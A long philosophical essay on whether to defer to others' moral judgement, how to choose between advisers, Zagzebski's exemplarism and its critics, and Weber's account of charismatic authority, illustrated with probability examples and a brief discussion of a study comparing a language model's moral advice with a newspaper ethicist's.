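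Sliwa, though an optimist about deference, is wary of it in Eleanor's case. She thinks that a friend who is generally reliable may not be reliable on a question that divides sensible people. She compares Eleanor to the owner of a painting that may or may not be a Monet. If distinguished experts have argued about it for years, the owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them. For the same reason, Sliwa thinks nobody could justifiably adopt a whole moral theory on another person's word. Her defence of deference therefore fits Susan and Anna, who know what they value and need help applying it, far better than it fits Tess, whose friend gave her a verdict on a highly contested question.

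Justified deference still requires that some people judge better than others. Many readers will resist this, and Sreenivasan (2015), in *A plea for moral deference*, traces their resistance to the Protestant Reformation and its idea that no human being controls the way to salvation. He calls the idea noble but thinks this does not show that it is true. Even if it were true, it would not rule out deference. If every normal adult could in principle work out every moral requirement, some would still have learned more than others because they were older, had seen more or had paid more attention. Everyone agrees that children should defer to their elders, and the gap between them does not suddenly close when the children come of age.

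In Sreenivasan's example, a poor cousin from the country asks to stay with the narrator for a few days while interviewing for a job. The narrator, who has a tiny flat and a baby, can offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel that he can barely afford, or ask a friend with more room to host him. He wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for the hotel, and he has a friend, Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. Most defenders of deference concede that asking Gina and doing as she says is faintly regrettable, but Sreenivasan does not.

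### The risk of getting it wrong

Enoch's *A defense of moral deference* (2014) gives optimists their most general argument. People ought to minimize their risk of acting wrongly, at least when everything else is equal. If you know that someone else is more likely than you to be right about a question, and you go with your own answer anyway, you run a higher risk than you need to. So deferring is sometimes morally required, and Enoch thinks it can even be admirable. Fritz reports that Enoch uses himself as the example. Emotion easily sways Enoch's judgement about going to war, and a colleague of his judges such matters more carefully. They have often disagreed at first about a particular military action, and over time Enoch has come round to his colleague's view.

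Suppose you judge questions of this kind correctly 70% of the time and your colleague does so 90% of the time. Over a hundred questions, you would make about thirty mistakes on your own and about ten if you always deferred to your colleague. Deferring makes a difference only when you disagree. If each question has two possible answers and your mistakes are independent of your colleague's, you will disagree on about 34 questions. Your colleague will be right on about 27 of those and you on about 7, so deferring avoids about twenty mistakes. If your mistakes tend to coincide with your colleague's, you will disagree less often, but deferring will still avoid about twenty mistakes because your colleague is still right on twenty more questions than you are.

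You gain nothing by deferring to an adviser whose judgment is no better than yours. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that people distrust moral deference in general because they picture someone deferring to an equal, which would look pointless on any subject.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is equally bad. If most of your thirty mistakes were opposing small interventions that would have done some good, and your colleague's ten include approving the bombing of a city, you may do better to trust yourself. The calculation also takes the success rates as given, and each rate applies to only one kind of question. A person who judges wars well may be no better than anyone else at deciding what to tell an anxious mother.

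Enoch's condition that everything else be equal gives pessimists room to object. Hills could say that everything else is not equal, since the person who defers gives up moral understanding. One could also apply Enoch's principle to a lifetime of deference. If someone who always asks gradually becomes a worse judge, and one day has nobody to ask, then deferring today may raise their total risk of acting wrongly. This is a reason to think hard about some of the questions one defers on, but it would be a poor reason to get the present question wrong.

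Sliwa responds to a related worry, that acting on someone's word earns less moral credit. Suppose Sam knows that his friend is the better judge but decides by himself and happens to reach the right answer. Sliwa thinks he still deserves blame for risking a child's life. She finds it strange to worry about who gets full credit for the rescue.

Enoch defends moral deference but grants that it is "fishy". In *Moral Deference* (preprint), he links the unease to the emotions that go with moral judgements. A good person feels for the drowning child rather than for "whatever turns out to be right", which is all that a bare verdict gives her to care about. Enoch notices the same unease about any evidence that shows an act is wrong without showing why, whether or not it comes from another person. If he is right, the listener still has reason to accept a verdict, but she has something left to do after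 accepting it.

### Choosing between advisers

Enoch's argument helps only people who know who the better judge is. The credentials problem is that people who need a moral adviser are in no position to check the advice, since anyone who could tell good moral advice from bad would have little need of an adviser. McGrath describes this as a problem of calibration. We can test a weather forecaster by waiting for the weather, but to test a moral adviser on disputed questions, we would have to know the right answers, and the only way to find them is to do the moral reasoning ourselves.

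Sliwa has several replies. McGrath's method could not identify medical experts either, since a question that outsiders could check would not be controversial. We rely on other people's eyesight although we can only test it with our own eyes, and on their mathematics although we can only test it by doing mathematics. And if the lack of an independent check makes a friend's judgement suspect, it makes one's own suspect too. These are good replies to the view that people should fall back on their own judgement, but they are less help to someone whose two advisers contradict each other.

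Suppose you are right 70% of the time, as before, and have two advisers. One is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, no better than a coin toss on a question with two answers. You don't know which is which. If you pick the better one with probability *p* and believe what he says, you will be right with probability 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.4*p*. This exceeds 0.7 only when *p* is more than one half. If you choose at random, you are still right 70% of the time, and if you are somewhat drawn to the wrong kind of person, you do worse than if you had asked nobody.

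In other cases, the break-even chance of picking the better adviser is your own success rate minus the worse adviser's, divided by the gap between the two advisers' rates. Someone who is right 60% of the time gains from deferring if she picks the better adviser more than a quarter of the time, while someone who is right 85% of the time has to pick correctly more than seven times in eight. People with worse judgment therefore need less skill in choosing an adviser, but they are also likely to have less of that skill.

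The most obvious evidence people have about an adviser is how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose you put ten test questions to both advisers, choose the one who agrees with you more often, and toss a coin if they tie. If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the better adviser will agree with you on about 66% of questions and the worse one on 50%, so you will pick the better one about 77% of the time. Your imperfect judgement can therefore lead you to someone with better judgement, which partly answers the credentials problem.

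Now suppose the worse adviser shares your blind spots. He is wrong whenever you are, and sometimes also when you are right, so he is still right only half the time. He will agree with you on 80% of questions, so the test will now usually lead you to choose him.

| How you decide | Chance of picking the better adviser | Chance of being right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for yourself | – | 70% |
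| Toss a coin between the advisers | 50% | 70% |
| Ten test questions, unrelated mistakes | about 77% | about 81% |
| Ten test questions, worse adviser shares your blind spots | about 26% | about 60% |

The last row may describe many real cases. People mostly choose advisers from among friends who grew up in the same place, read the same things and belong to the same party or church. An adviser who confirms what they already think seems wise to them.

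One remedy is to test advisers only on cases that nearly everyone agrees about. This rules out some dangerous people, such as anyone who thinks it fine to torture someone for fun. But nearly everybody passes, including both of the advisers above, and a perfect record on easy questions shows little about hard ones. Enoch's record with his colleague is better evidence, because it covers hard questions on which they first disagreed. But if the colleague is unusually persuasive, Enoch would have come round to his view over time whether or not it was correct. To count as evidence of the colleague's good judgement, the change of mind should come from something other than the colleague, such as the way the war turned out or an argument that Enoch met elsewhere.

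Consistency is easier to check. An adviser who condemns a lie when a rival tells it but excuses the same lie in a friend is wrong about at least one of them, and the listener can see this without knowing which verdict is correct. Passing this test shows much less than failing it, because a fanatic who applies one terrible principle to every case is more consistent than most decent people, who have several principles and feel torn between them.

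A listener can also ask for reasons, as Sliwa recommends. The answer will often show whether the adviser has thought about the question or even understood it. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, goes further and argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and rely on it when advising others. Without it, she might know many moral truths and still give others too little ground for trusting her. His proposal helps someone who already knows which theory is correct, but few people who need advice do. They have to judge whether the reasons sound good, which is still useful because following an argument is usually easier than finding one. But this test favours articulate people. Peter's housemates might do badly on it, because they noticed things about the candidates that they could not always get him to see.

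Disinterest matters because self-interest is a common source of error. The couple who wonder whether the richer parents should pay more for the wedding will save money if the answer is yes, so they do well to ask somebody who won't. But a person with nothing at stake may also have had no occasion to learn about the subject. In Jones's example, the women in the house have more to lose than Peter if a sexist man moves in, which is probably partly why they have become so good at recognising one. An adviser's stake in the answer is therefore a reason to look for bias, and sometimes also a reason to think she knows the subject.

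Agreement among several judges can be strong evidence even if none of them is outstanding. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority of them will be right about 78% of the time, and a majority of five will do better still. The advantage disappears if they all took their views from one preacher. If a widespread prejudice makes each judge worse than chance, the majority will be wrong more often than any one of them. For example, if three judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

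None of these signs is reliable alone, but they tend to fail for different reasons. A flatterer who shares a listener's prejudices will do well on agreement with her but badly on disinterest, and a fanatic may give himself away on the easy cases. Someone who does well on all of them is more likely than not to be trustworthy, and with two advisers like those above, that is enough to make deferring worthwhile.

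### Ethicists as advisers

Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses the claim that training in philosophy makes people's moral intuitions more reliable, which would be a reason to defer to philosophers who specialise in ethics. Supporters of the claim often compare philosophers with mathematicians and physicists, whose judgements nobody doubts merely because untrained people get the same questions wrong. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, while ethicists disagree about most of the questions a person might want to ask them.

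One could look instead at how ethicists live. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors from other departments about topics such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and compared some of their answers with direct evidence of what they did. Ethicists held stricter views on a few issues, such as eating meat, but Schwitzgebel and Rust found no issue on which ethicists behaved clearly better than both other groups.

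This is a problem for anyone who hoped to recognise good moral judges by their conduct, but it does not show that ethicists judge badly. Julia Driver, as Cholbi reports, distinguishes people who are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, people who act better than others, and people with more insight into the nature of morality. Someone may be good in one of these ways but not the others, just as a fluent speaker may know little grammar. An ethicist who eats beef but calls it wrong could be a good judge with a weak will. Her verdict even has something in its favour, since it goes against her own interest. The survey does suggest that years of professional thinking about right and wrong do not make a person noticeably better in everyday life.

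Another way to look for expertise is to ask the people who receive advice to rate it. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who read both rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

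The word "perceived" in the paper's title is important because Dillion and colleagues had no list of right answers to compare the advice with, so they could measure only what readers thought of it. The credentials problem puts those readers' ability to recognise good moral advice in doubt. They may have favoured advice that was clear and kind, or that agreed with what they already believed, and the last row of the table shows how choosing in that way can leave a listener with the worse adviser. The model may have given better advice than Appiah, but one would also expect high ratings if it was merely better at pleasing readers. The ratings are therefore much better evidence of whom people will believe than of who gives better advice.

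### Whether pessimists can ignore disagreement

If Tess should not believe that eating meat is wrong just because her friend says so, then perhaps someone who already has a moral view need not reconsider it just because a friend disagrees. Hills argues for something close to this. She distinguishes evidence that could help explain why a moral claim is true, such as new information about how farms treat animals, from evidence that could not, such as the fact that a sensible person believes the claim. She thinks people who aim at moral understanding should form and revise their moral beliefs only in response to the first kind. On this view, the mere fact that somebody disagrees would never be a reason to change one's mind.

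Fritz argues that this does not follow from pessimism. A person who learns that someone disagrees with her can switch to the other view, give up her own view without adopting another, or keep it but hold it less firmly. Only switching is deference. To show that the milder responses don't harm moral understanding, Fritz imagines Ephraim and Wanda, who both form all their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons. Wanda also follows a rule that when she learns that the great majority of people who have thought about a question for longer than she has reject her answer, she becomes slightly less confident, but never enough to give the answer up. She still understands everything that Ephraim does, and can explain her views in her own words, apply them to new cases and act for the right reasons.

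Giving up a belief altogether seems worse for moral understanding, since a person cannot understand why something is wrong if she no longer believes that it is. But people also suspend judgement when they need time to think, and no pessimist objects to that. Fritz points out that someone who wants to understand moral truths also wants to avoid seeming to understand moral falsehoods, and a reliable person's disagreement can be a sign that she is doing so. Howell's worry about isolated beliefs does not apply either, because a person who drops or weakens a belief adds nothing to her outlook that might clash with the rest.

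Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, reach much the same conclusion by asking what testimony is evidence of. Suppose you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, and the nine other people at the table, who are as good at arithmetic as you, all get £17.99. Their answers are evidence that you made a mistake, and it would be strange not to become less sure of yours. A pessimist can treat moral disagreement in the same way while denying that anyone should form a moral belief from testimony. Becoming less sure can also change how you feel. If you become less certain that a supposed enemy really wronged you, you may resent him less.

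Lee and colleagues tentatively conclude that moral testimony should lead people to revise their views in different circumstances than ordinary testimony should, because morality is closely connected to action. They also think that, of the familiar arguments for pessimism, the appeal to autonomy has the best chance of showing that people may disregard moral disagreement. Fritz is more dismissive of that appeal. A pessimist could also ignore disagreement if she believed that nobody else's moral judgement was ever more reliable than her own, but Enoch's colleague is a counterexample to that belief.

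How far you should change your view when someone disagrees with you depends on how reliable that person is. Suppose again that you are right 70% of the time on questions with two answers, and that your mistakes are unrelated to your adviser's. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees with you, the chance that you are right falls from 70% to about 21%. If the adviser is as reliable as you are, it falls to 50%. If he is right only half the time, it stays at 70%. So the credentials problem matters to pessimists as well, since they have to judge how reliable the other person is before deciding whether to keep their own view.

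A pessimist who disagrees with the 90% adviser can't reasonably keep her belief, but her pessimism counts against adopting his, even though the odds are nearly four to one that he is right. If nothing urgent depends on the answer, she can suspend judgement and keep thinking. If she has to vote or decide what to tell her family tonight, she can follow his advice without adopting his belief, which lowers her risk of acting wrongly as much as full deference would.

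## Learning from people one admires

Living in the nurse's house changed Edith more than a friend's remark changed Tess. Exemplarism, the theory of the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, starts with admirable people like the nurse and explains goodness by reference to them. Most moral philosophers would first say what goodness is and then explain that the nurse has some of it.

### Pointing at good people

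Zagzebski takes her model from a theory of reference that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. On this theory, they could do so because the word "water" never stood for a description. It meant, roughly, whatever is the same liquid as *that*, where the speaker points at a lake or a cup. Someone with entirely the wrong idea about water could therefore still talk about it, and chemists could later discover its structure. By contrast, nobody can talk about hammers without some idea of what a hammer is.

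On Linda Zagzebski's view, "good person" refers in the same way as "water". People could pick out water by pointing at it before they knew its chemical makeup. Similarly, good persons are "persons like that", where the speaker points at someone such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. The speaker doesn't need to know what makes that person good and may even be wrong about it.

Zagzebski uses admiration to identify exemplars, but because admiration can be mistaken, she relies on it only after it has survived reflection and other people's criticism. Her later book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017, quoted in Marchetti 2018), describes the test. We learn more about the person, reflect on our own emotion and the emotions of people we trust, and see whether we still admire them. Admiration usually fades if, for example, an act that looked generous turns out to have been selfish.

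Once people have picked out some exemplars, they can study them through biographies, stories and psychological research to learn what, if anything, they have in common, much as chemists studied water to learn what it is. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, allows that exemplars may have nothing deep in common, so that "good person" would be more like "tasty drink" than like "water". She thinks it more plausible that there are several different ways of being good.

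She defines the other moral terms by pointing at the same people. A virtue is a trait we admire in people like that. A good outcome is one they aim at, and a good life is one they desire. The right act in a situation is the one they would think the balance of reasons favours, and a duty is an act they would feel guilty about not doing. These definitions don't settle whether modesty, for instance, is a virtue, and an inquirer would have to study the people we admire to find out.

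Finally, the theory has a built-in motive, because admirers want to imitate the people they admire. Zagzebski admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died with his companions on his expedition to the South Pole in 1912. She does not want to go to the Pole, but she would like to be the kind of person who could. In the 2017 book she says that a learner pictures herself as like the person she admires, acts out that picture and gradually grows into it.

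### What Edith picks up

Suppose the nurse stops at the neighbour's fence every morning to check whether the dog has water. Edith, walking beside her, looks too. After a few months Edith notices the empty bowl first, and it bothers her. She has acquired a habit of attention and a concern without being told anything she could take on trust. Her view about meat grows out of that habit and concern.

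Edith's feelings came before her new view, so the view isn't isolated in the way Howell thinks deferred beliefs tend to be. Faced with the plate of mussels, she will probably wonder, like Arjun, whether mussels suffer. She may still be no better than Tess at explaining her view, so she has only part of what Hills means by moral understanding.

This kind of influence is also harder to check. Tess's friend made one claim, and Tess can later find out that it was false. Edith is absorbing a whole way of living, and if the nurse is also needlessly hard on herself or suspicious of strangers, Edith may pick up those traits along with the kindness and never notice.

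Exemplarism still involves some deference. Putnam was bad at recognising elm trees, but he could talk about them because other people in his community could recognise them. Zagzebski says that a person can likewise refer to good people without being able to pick them out, as long as somebody in her community can. Someone who has only heard that Francis was good is deferring about whom to admire. Zagzebski acknowledges this disadvantage and wants as many people as possible to learn to recognise exemplars for themselves, mostly through stories.

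### Whether admiration is enough

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could do morality a worse service than to derive it from examples. He argued that we have to judge every example, even Jesus, by moral principles before we know whether it deserves to be a model. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, opens his case against Zagzebski with this passage. If Kant is right, Edith could admire the nurse for her kindness only because she already knew that kindness is good, and exemplarism is circular.

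Zagzebski replies that we see people as admirable in the course of admiring them, without first judging that they are. On this view, we can recognise exemplars before we have any moral concepts.

But people also admire things other than goodness. Stueber mentions physical prowess, fame and money, and cites Adam Smith's warning that admiration for the rich and powerful is the greatest cause of moral corruption. As Kant argued, we seem to need an idea of what morality is to tell moral admiration from other kinds. Zagzebski tries to distinguish them by counting only acquired excellences, not natural gifts such as height or good hair.

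Paris (2022) argues in *The aesthetics of ethics* that this doesn't work. People acquire many excellences that have nothing to do with virtue, and a terrorist may have acquired great courage. Kindness also depends partly on temperament, just as singing depends partly on talent, and Paris sees no reason to think that ordinary people could more easily live like Mother Teresa than sing like Maria Callas. He proposes reviving the older idea that virtue is beautiful. It would be odd to call a dictator's determination beautiful, even if we admire it, but we might well call the nurse's kindness beautiful. Some psychologists likewise distinguish admiration for skill from "elevation", a warmer feeling people have when they witness goodness.

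Paris describes Edith's reaction better than Zagzebski does, since Edith doesn't feel about the nurse as she would about a brilliant pianist. But he holds that something is beautiful only if it pleases most competent judges, and he assumes that the people who take pleasure in virtue are good moral judges, so his account is still circular, though less directly.

The circle may be a minor problem if exemplars only have to improve a morality that people already have. Stueber cites research showing that children know from about the age of three that hitting someone would be wrong even if their teacher allowed it. They understand the idea of doing more than duty requires only later, and he thinks moral admiration depends on that idea. This counts against Zagzebski's aim of basing all moral concepts on exemplars, but not against Edith's case, because she already had a conscience when she rented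 the room.

### Whose admiration

A more practical worry is that people learn whom to admire from those around them. In *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism*, Kotsonis (2020) points out that in classical Athens owning slaves did not stop anyone from being admired. An Athenian who judged right and wrong by the people he admired would have concluded that slavery was at least acceptable. Homer's Odysseus is brave and clever, while his wife Penelope is patient and loyal, so Greek boys who modelled themselves on him would have learned different virtues from girls who modelled themselves on her. Kotsonis thinks men and women are still given different models, for instance in the many action films in which men take revenge and women are love interests.

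Argument may not be a much better guide than admiration. Aristotle argued for slavery at length, and Kotsonis himself quotes Aristotle's claim that men are by nature superior to women. But a stranger can attack the premises of Aristotle's argument for slavery, as Arjun could attack his colleague's. Admiration for a slave owner is harder to challenge. One partial check is to imagine the same trait in a different person. Someone who admires patience in Penelope can ask whether he would admire it in Odysseus. If he wouldn't, he has learned that he is admiring obedience to a role.

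Zagzebski would add that people admire exemplars from outside their own communities, as non-Christians admire Francis. Outsiders also often notice what is missing in another community's heroes, which gives the two sides something definite to discuss. Birondo (2017), in a review of *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, worries that she may end up settling disagreements between cultures by "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll". Her chosen hero, Leopold Socha, was a sewer inspector and former thief who hid Jews in the sewers of a Polish city under Nazi occupation. At first he did it only for pay, and when the survivors emerged he proudly told bystanders, "These are my Jews". Zagzebski thinks we will admire his courage on reflection, but as Birondo says, some of us will do so with reservations.

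All sides discuss Hitler as a test case. Kotsonis says that most Germans admired Hitler and had the same capacity for reflection as anyone else. Kotsonis quotes Zagzebski's hypothesis that a conscientious Nazi would have compared Hitler with other people he admired, and his own reaction with those of people he trusted, but answers that only a small minority, who presumably needed exemplars least, saw through the propaganda. Stueber explains that the second comparison would fail because people mostly trust members of their own group. A Nazi who consulted those he trusted would have heard his own opinion repeated.

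In 2010 Zagzebski conceded that a community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of the good was mistaken. Three years later she thought we could not be wrong about most exemplars, because "good" refers to people like them. She added in a note that if a group routinely calls brutal and greedy people good, it disagrees with the rest of us about what "good" means. This is uncomfortable because it suggests that committed Nazis who called Hitler good were using their own word correctly. Her earlier answer is closer to what most people would want to say, but it requires some standard by which a whole community's admiration can be wrong, and it is hard to see where an exemplarist could find one.

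Another of Zagzebski's main examples, the saint Jean Vanier, shows that reflection can achieve little without new facts. Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without learning disabilities live together. People admired him for half a century, including many who knew him well and could easily compare impressions. In 2020, the year after his death, L'Arche published an inquiry which found that he had had manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women, often while acting as their spiritual guide. Zagzebski can fairly say that most people stopped admiring him once they knew. But they knew because women had testified to what he did, and they didn't need another exemplar to see that it was wrong.

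### Heroes, saints and ordinary people

Even a hero may be a poor model. Grigoletto (2018) describes a 2009 crash in which a car hit a tree and caught fire. Two off-duty firefighters from Milwaukee, the brothers John and Joel Rechlitz, climbed into the burning car to help a mother and her two small children, and suffered severe burns. Nobody blamed the bystanders who stayed outside.

Suppose one of those bystanders wants to follow the brothers' example. He could draw the general lesson that he ought to be ready to make sacrifices for others, and use his own judgement about when and how. Or he could resolve to climb into the next burning car he sees. Grigoletto calls the second course "strict emulation" and raises three problems with it. The bystander has no training, so he may be unable to do what the brothers did. Knowing this, he may admire them without feeling any urge to act. And he may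 get a distorted idea of duty, because heroes often say afterwards that they only did what they had to. One of the brothers said there had been "no question" about what they were going to do. If duty were whatever such people feel bound to do, nearly everyone would be failing to do their duty most of the time.

Zagzebski doesn't recommend strict emulation, which amounts to copying. She advises people to acquire an exemplar's traits before they imitate any acts, since the same act may be wise in one person and foolish in another. Someone who has made two incompatible promises and lied to get out of one can't ask what an exemplar would do in his place, because an exemplar wouldn't have got into that situation. She also suggests starting with people who are better than oneself, but not so much better that one can't see how to become like them. This advice deals fairly well with the first two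 problems.

The third is harder to answer because, whichever way we follow exemplars, her definition of duty refers to what they would feel guilty about not doing. Grigoletto suggests treating the general lesson as everyone's duty and the feat itself as going beyond duty. He also suggests admiring particular deeds and traits instead of whole persons. He admires his grandmother's devotion to her family, for example, though he knows that she cheats at cards. This advice would help Edith avoid taking on the nurse's suspicion of strangers.

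Kant would have approved of much of this. In the *Groundwork*, he says that imitation has no place in morality but that examples can encourage us, since they prove that people can do what duty requires. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he warns teachers against holding up a good boy as a model to a naughty one, because the naughty boy will only learn to hate the good one. Kant thinks the pupil should compare himself with the moral law instead.

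Yet Kant also describes a successful lesson, in which a teacher tells a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people press to join in slandering Anne Boleyn, first with gifts and then with threats. As the pressure rises and the man still refuses, the boy moves from approval to admiration and finally to a lively wish to be such a man himself. The boy's response is close to Edith's experience, so Kant gives exemplars a larger role than his remark about imitation suggests. But he denies that the honest man can be the moral standard. He also dislikes teaching morality through tales of extravagantly noble deeds, for much the same reason that Grigoletto distrusts heroes.

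Wanting to be like someone is also not enough to become like them. *Rethinking emulation*, a 2025 paper, argues that admiration is too simple a motive to explain how people acquire the full range of virtues, and that Zagzebski cannot explain how they develop practical wisdom, the ability to make good decisions in particular cases. Edith may come to care about the neighbour's dog as much as the nurse does and still not know whether to confront the neighbour, report him or quietly fill the bowl. The paper instead proposes a two-step process of role modelling. Zagzebski's account does not rule out adding such a process, but the objection shows that admiration alone cannot explain how character develops.

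### Why the exemplar's reasons should count

When Stueber was growing up in Germany in the 1970s, every boy he knew admired the footballer Gerd Müller. They pretended to be Müller, with good reason, but understood that admiring him didn't give them sufficient reason to become footballers. Morality isn't optional in that way, so Stueber asks how admiration could give moral reasons their force. Zagzebski answers that when we emulate a morally admirable person, we take up her point of view and so come to share her reasons. Stueber objects that imagining somebody's reasons is different from having them. Someone can understand why a nurse she admires doesn't eat meat and still ask why those reasons should matter to her.

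His alternative comes from Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). According to Smith, we judge each other by putting ourselves in the other person's place, and we tend to approve of an act if we can share the feelings that led to it. By itself this only shows what people like us approve of, so Smith brings in an impartial spectator, an imagined observer with ordinary human feelings who knows the relevant facts and has nothing to gain. Stueber compares him to someone watching a football match on television who understands the game but supports neither team.

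Stueber then tries to show why anyone should care what this spectator thinks. When Edith imagines the nurse's reasons in enough detail, they make sense to her as reasons a person could live by. If she keeps eating meat, she owes herself an explanation of why those reasons don't move her. Saying that she and the nurse are different people isn't a good enough answer, so she has to look at both points of view as a third person would. Admiration can make her take the nurse's reasons seriously, but it doesn't determine whether they are good.

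This sensibly treats the exemplar as more than a curiosity but less than an authority. The problem of local norms remains, however. An Athenian who imagined an impartial spectator would probably have imagined a free Athenian man. Imagining Stueber's spectator helps more with bias that comes from self-interest or affection than with bias that everyone around shares.

Marchetti thinks Zagzebski misunderstands what exemplars are for. He draws on the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who valued novels because they cure readers of what he called egotism, the assumption that one already knows everything one needs to choose well. On this view, an exemplar unsettles and changes us, but doesn't necessarily make us more like the exemplar. Even a bad person can do this. Marchetti's example is Walter White, the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Edith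 might come to see her own life as thoughtless compared with the nurse's, and end up with commitments that the nurse never had.

Marchetti's exemplars are less likely to pass on their faults, since nobody is trying to copy them. But people can be unsettled without being improved. Carl also came home with his old certainties gone, and people have left political rallies in the same state and gone on to do terrible things. To tell the good cases from the bad, we need a view about which changes are for the better, and Marchetti deliberately avoids giving one.

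### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

Edith's change raises a puzzle about reasons whichever of these accounts is right. If she sets out to care more about animals, it isn't clear what her reason could be, since they don't yet matter much to her. The American philosopher Agnes Callard discusses this puzzle in *Aspiration* (2018), using examples such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love classical music. The student can't act on a love she doesn't yet have. Nor can her reason be just something she already wants, such as a good grade, because then she would have no reason to keep listening after the exam.

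Callard answers that the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a better reason to come. She has a dim idea of what is good about the music and knows that the idea is inadequate. The grade may help keep her listening, but she would be disappointed if it were all she got from the course. Callard contrasts this with ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she already grasps, such as money or fame. An aspirant is trying to learn the value of what she pursues, and she judges her present efforts by the standard of the person she is trying to become.

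Callard's account fits Edith well. "I want to be like her" is a reason she can't yet spell out. Her first meals without meat may have been partly an attempt to please the nurse. If she is aspiring, she sees that as a poor reason and hopes to outgrow it. We could test whether she is aspiring by seeing what she cooks after she moves out. The account also allows the change to be Edith's own, even though someone else set it off, because Edith does the work of learning to care.

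A mentor can help with that work. Someone who already loves music can choose which piece the student should hear next, and can point out progress that she doesn't notice herself. The mentor's approval also gives the student a reason to persevere until the music itself is reason enough. But the student has to come to appreciate the music herself. Relying on a mentor therefore closely resembles deference, except that both mentor and student expect it to end. Tess could treat her friend's verdict the same way, relying on it while she tries to find reasons of her own.

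Callard shows how it can be rational to follow someone towards a value one doesn't yet understand. But partway through, an aspirant has little evidence about whether the value is real. A recruit to a cult may also feel that his current reasons are inadequate and that he will understand later, and his mentor will tell him that his doubts only show how far he has to go. If the training succeeds, he will be grateful for it whether or not the value is real, so his gratitude isn't evidence either way. The recruit needs friends outside the group and a mentor who tolerates questions.

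### Exemplars and leaders

The German philosopher Max Scheler distinguished exemplars from leaders in an essay published after his death in 1928. A leader knows that he leads, wants to be followed, and needs living followers who know that he leads them. An exemplar need not know that he has followers, and may be long dead or fictional. Scheler also thought that calling someone a leader implies nothing about his worth, since both saviours and demagogues lead, but that people always see their own exemplars as good, even when they are mistaken.

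The nurse is an exemplar in this sense, though she probably doesn't know it. She isn't trying to win anyone over, so she has no reason to adjust her behaviour for Edith, and this makes her behaviour better evidence of her character. But she also can't correct a misunderstanding she doesn't know about. If she gave up meat thirty years ago because her doctor advised it for her heart, Edith has learned a concern for animals from a choice made for health reasons. Edith's new concern may still be a good one, but the nurse's character gives it less support than Edith thinks.

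Carl's speaker could have corrected any misunderstanding from the stage, but he wanted the people in that hall to follow him, and he chose what they saw and heard with that in mind. The roles of leader and exemplar can also merge. Leaders often tell their life stories in a way that makes them look like exemplars, and an exemplar who learns that she has admirers may begin to want more of them.

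## How charisma works on followers and why it is criticised

The speaker at Carl's meeting held no office and could not have fined or dismissed anyone, yet people left feeling they had a new duty. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command them. Legal authority rests on rules, so people obey a tax inspector because of the post she holds, and only in matters of tax. Traditional authority rests on long custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one person. Followers trust in the leader's holiness, heroism or exemplary character and accept whatever order the leader reveals or lays down.

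For Weber's purposes, what mattered was how followers regarded a leader, not whether he really had a gift or was good. Weber's examples include shamans and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a swindler. He put them on the same level as the men most people would call the greatest heroes and saviours.

Followers create charismatic authority by recognising it, but neither they nor the leader see it that way. Weber says that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on the crowd's opinion, and that war leaders despised men who stayed at home even when joining was voluntary. Because they treat recognition as a duty, a listener who doubts the leader has let him down, whereas someone unconvinced by an argument has merely not changed his mind. When Carl's speaker told the audience that they were the generation that would end this, anyone who went home undecided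 had in a small way deserted the cause.

This authority also has no fixed limits. If a prophet announced a new view of marriage, his followers would rearrange their households to fit it, but a tax inspector has no such authority. Weber thought every charismatic leader would have to agree with the saying "It is written… but I say unto you". The leader proclaims new obligations, and his followers accept them because they come from him. He has disciples instead of officials, pays no salaries, and settles each dispute without rules or precedents.

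Weber expects a charismatic leader to lose his authority if he goes without success for long, and above all if his followers do not benefit. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after floods and droughts, which people took as signs that the emperor lacked the necessary virtue. *Charisma and Representation* (2018), a blog essay, describes the follower's trust as an extremely strong prior, meaning a belief held with great confidence before new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a setback is four times as likely under a bad leader as under a good one. A voter who is 60% sure that her leader is good will be only 27% sure after one setback. A devoted follower who starts at 99% will be 96% sure after one setback, 86% after two, 61% after three and 28% after four. Followers can therefore seem immune to evidence for years and then leave quite suddenly, while being rational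 throughout, except perhaps at the beginning.

But success, the one test that Weber's leader can't avoid, is hardly a test of the values he preaches. A general's victories give his soldiers reason to trust him about the next battle, but not about how to treat prisoners.

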